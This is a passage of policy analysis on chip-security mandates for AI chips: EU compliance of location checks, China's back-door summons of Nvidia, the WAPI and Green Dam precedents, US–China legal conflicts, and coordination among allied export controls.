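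A timed ping could probably satisfy the act. The act defines a product's intended purpose largely by what the maker's own documents say, and a ping reveals very little, which weakens the objection that reporting a GPU's location to an American server has nothing to do with its purpose of computing. Nvidia would have to describe the check openly. It would also be wise to keep the check out of its security updates, because users must be able to turn off automatic installation, and the act calls for security fixes to be separate from new features where feasible.

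An operating licence would be harder to defend, because a chip that stops working when a foreign agency does not renew its licence is not keeping its basic functions available. A concealed kill switch would be even harder to defend, because the act requires makers to keep out unauthorised users and limit the ways a product can be accessed. No European authority has ruled on any of these components.

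Individual European governments can set extra requirements for particular uses, including defence, and can restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons such as a foreign government's influence. France could allow Nvidia to sell chips that report to an American server and still keep them out of its military data centres. But governments cannot add cybersecurity requirements to the sale of a product that complies with the act, so Germany could not on its own require a location check in every AI chip for cybersecurity reasons.

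Nvidia's own tracking tool already sends customers' data to Nvidia, and TecnoAndroid notes that it raises practical questions for European cloud companies. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that would break European law. A server's approximate location is unlikely to cause problems under that rule, but a record of which customer used which chips might.

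### China's summons to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia had announced earlier that month that it would resume selling the chip in China. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to hand over documents.

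The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door. It was partly right about tracking, because the chips already held the keys that a location check needs. Nobody has shown that the H20 could be shut down remotely. The regulator seems to have mistaken claims about what the hardware could support for claims about what it was doing.

Nvidia denied within a week that its chips had back doors, kill switches or spyware. Thubron thought in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* that the denial was unlikely to persuade the Chinese authorities, and it evidently did not. In August 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September, the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

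Sales of the more powerful H200, which President Trump allowed in December 2025, have also disappointed Nvidia. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reported that by late 2026 American chipmakers had approval to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and AMD's MI325X. But Nvidia was selling few H200s because the Chinese government had been slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, or fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. The Business Times reported in December that Nvidia had since stopped selling the H200 in China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

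It is unclear how much of this comes from fear of back doors, because China also wants customers for its own chipmakers and a security inquiry can help provide them. Some of the buyers with most to fear from an American back door do not seem very worried. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partner companies had won bids since 2022 to supply institutions that Washington had blacklisted for military ties. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips by name. The records do not show what the suppliers delivered, but a military laboratory would be unlikely to request Nvidia chips if it truly believed Nvidia could switch off its computers.

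The regulator's statement showed that American proposals make the security argument easier to use, even if that argument is a pretext. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and its two companions to the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### WAPI and Green Dam

China has tried at least twice to put its own components into foreign companies' products, and it met much the same objections it now makes to the US government.

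In 2003 the Chinese government announced that wireless networking equipment sold in China would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI instead of the one built into ordinary wifi. It cited security, which was a sound reason because early wifi encryption was notoriously weak. But the government kept WAPI's encryption algorithm secret and licensed it to only about two dozen Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of these companies, possibly a competitor, and show it technical details of their products.

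China's deadline for complying with its WAPI wifi standard was 1 June 2004. Intel said it would stop selling its wifi chips in China rather than comply, and senior American officials took up the case. In April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. The international standards body rejected WAPI two years later.

Around 2009 Chinese regulators revived WAPI through phone approvals. They began approving mobile phones with wifi, provided the phones also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhone in China had no wifi, and in 2010 Apple released a version with both wifi and WAPI. By then the algorithm was public, and adding it cost far less than giving up the world's largest phone market.

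In May 2009 China's industry ministry told computer makers to supply Green Dam, a web-filtering program, with every PC sold in the country from 1 July, which left them about six weeks. The ministry said the program would protect children from pornography, but it also blocked political material. After less than 12 hours of testing, researchers at the University of Michigan found that any website a user visited could exploit the program to take control of the computer. They also found that its makers had copied parts of it from an American product.

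Chinese internet users ridiculed the program, foreign business groups protested, and the American government complained that the order might break trade rules. The ministry postponed the requirement hours before it was due to start. In August 2009 it said that only schools and other public places would have to use the software.

Green Dam supports Nvidia's argument better than the Clipper chip does, because China's industry ministry ordered it installed on millions of computers and it made them less secure. The ministry allowed no time for outsiders to test it. The Chip Security Act would allow a year, and the software in Nvidia's tool is open to inspection, so a location check could avoid the same mistake.

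Both Chinese mandates also depended on foreign companies that could threaten to leave China and had the support of a powerful government. The United States has more leverage over AI chips because the main designers are American, and Nvidia cannot escape an American export rule by giving up one market.

### When one government requires what another bans

If the United States required a location check in exported AI chips and China banned such checks, no chip subject to the American rule could legally be shipped to China. Companies usually handle conflicting product rules by building two versions, as Apple did with its Chinese iPhone. This works when each government regulates only what is sold on its own territory, but a chip exported to China would have to obey both laws.

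The Chip Security Act may allow inspections or company statements in place of a feature of the chip. However, inspections inside China need the Chinese government's cooperation, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign law-enforcement agencies without permission. A statement from the buyer would be easier to get but much less reliable. New Matrix, a Chinese company that Commerce cleared to handle H200s, gave an address at an industrial park near Beijing where reporters from *The New York Times* found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling.

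Nvidia could also lobby for a waiver, but the act's waiver is meant to address competition from untracked foreign chips. Its remaining option is to withdraw from China, which would have been a disaster for the company a few years ago but is now close to what its investors expect. The AI Overwatch Act would in any case block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

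The conflict could do more harm in countries that buy from one side and sell to the other. The Korea Times reports that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, Nvidia has reportedly told data-centre operators that more than half of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. If Beijing also forbade Chinese companies to rent chips that report to an American server, an operator in Johor might have to keep American chips for some tenants and Chinese chips for the rest in separate buildings.

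China has the legal means to apply such pressure. A 2021 regulation lets its commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts at least five Chinese economic-security laws since 2020. Some copy American tools, including the trade blacklist and controls on goods outside the country.

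Governments can retaliate against chip rules by restricting other goods. After BIS restricted overseas rentals in November 2026, China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Tom's Hardware reported that the US-China truce on rare-earth exports expires on 10 January 2027. Rare earths are used in electric motors and weapons, so carmakers could suffer if China restricted exports in a dispute over chip firmware.

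### Would buyers switch to Chinese chips?

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for American technology companies, predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". Mike Flynn of the council argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a mandate would make foreign customers think the American government controls the technology, though Flynn considers their present worries unfounded. Flynn accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are.

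For this to happen on a large scale, Chinese makers would need good enough chips, and enough of them to export. Their chips have been well behind Nvidia's in performance. Huawei said in September 2025 that its Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, would perform about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H200 has done that since 2024, and its Blackwell chips do more than twice as much. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips had nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's leading 72-chip system but used about four times the electricity. Buyers with cheap electricity might accept the higher consumption.

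Supply is the tighter limit. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. But in July 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China had "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". Both accounts may be true, because Nvidia's count could include old and weak chips. Nvidia also had a motive to emphasize China's domestic supply, as it was answering questions about its own products reaching the Chinese military.

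The smuggling is more persuasive evidence than either account. Chinese buyers would not have paid a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips on the scale that Epoch AI estimates if Huawei could have filled their orders. Since Huawei cannot meet demand at home, it has few chips to sell in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil. Its exports have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project to install 3,000 Huawei processors, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks the next day.

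Nvidia already says it will make foreign neoclouds install its tracking tool, so Chinese chip sellers could advertise their chips as "tracking-free" today, even without an American law requiring tracking.

Flynn's argument is stronger when applied to workloads. The bill then before the House committee raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", and a foreign bank or ministry has much better reasons to hide what it is computing than which country its servers are in. A buyer might well choose a slower chip to avoid having its workloads reported, or to avoid needing an operating licence that Washington could decline to renew.

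A cheap location check is unlikely to lose Nvidia many customers outside China in the next two or three years, and delay may do more damage than tracking. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that serve data centres, each fell nearly 20 per cent the day after BIS announced its November rule. Singapore began talks with American officials to keep supplies open for legitimate companies.

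The risk grows as Chinese chip output rises. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a related argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Brazil is one of the five countries that now need licences, and Gomes expects restrictions to push demand into unaudited channels unless governments offer a supervised alternative. A location check would be such an alternative if it came with easier access, but without any benefit to buyers it would give them another reason to switch suppliers once they could.

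### A common standard among chipmaking countries

An American mandate would be more durable if the few other countries that advanced chips depend on adopted it too. Taiwan makes most of the processors, South Korea makes most of their fast memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make much of the factory equipment. A shared rule would let designers build one version of each chip and would prevent South Korean or Japanese rivals from selling untracked ones. It could also partly address the complaint about American control, if servers in several countries ran the checks and no single government kept the results.

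Some researchers want to go further. Ansari describes a proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty promises countries access to civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections and a commitment not to build nuclear weapons. Similarly, countries might receive chips in return for allowing them to be tracked. Gomes also wants an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

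The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing forum for export controls, is poorly suited to coordinating a requirement for safety components in AI chips. Its members, about 40 countries including Russia, must all consent to changes in its lists of sensitive goods. CSIS found that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Instead, a few governments would have to agree among themselves and use their national laws.

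America's allies have narrower export control laws than the United States. CSIS found in an early 2025 survey that none of them had a meaningful equivalent of the American rule on foreign-made goods, and that the EU could not impose chip controls itself. But all the allies could add goods to a national control list without waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Netherlands did this for chipmaking machines in June 2023, under a clause of EU law that lets member states act for public security. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year, under a 1949 law.

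A government can require a component through its national export control list alone. Taiwan could ease exports of AI chips that have a location check, much as the American list eases exports of vehicle cameras that have a lock. This would be particularly effective because the chips ship from Taiwan.

Allied governments would find it harder than the United States to act on a failed check. BIS can blacklist a customer whose chips disappear. EU countries have no export blacklist and would have to use sanctions, and Japan's list covers only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own blacklist in June 2025, after the CSIS survey.

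Companies can also avoid a national rule by moving operations abroad. In 2019 Japan required licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries. TSMC could not move as quickly, because an AI chip factory takes years to build, but a cloud company could choose to put its next data centre in another country.

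Congress may press allies to act. The Match Act directs American officials to negotiate with key allies about chipmaking equipment and then to impose controls on foreign companies directly. Using the same sequence for chip components could produce a common rule fairly quickly. But it would also confirm the suspicion that the standard was Washington's, and a shared standard is supposed to remove that suspicion.

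CSIS concluded that willingness and enforcement staff, as well as legal powers, help explain why allies lag behind American controls. Japan and the Netherlands already had the powers they needed when the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but their own rules did not take effect until July and September 2023. China imported $5 billion of the equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.
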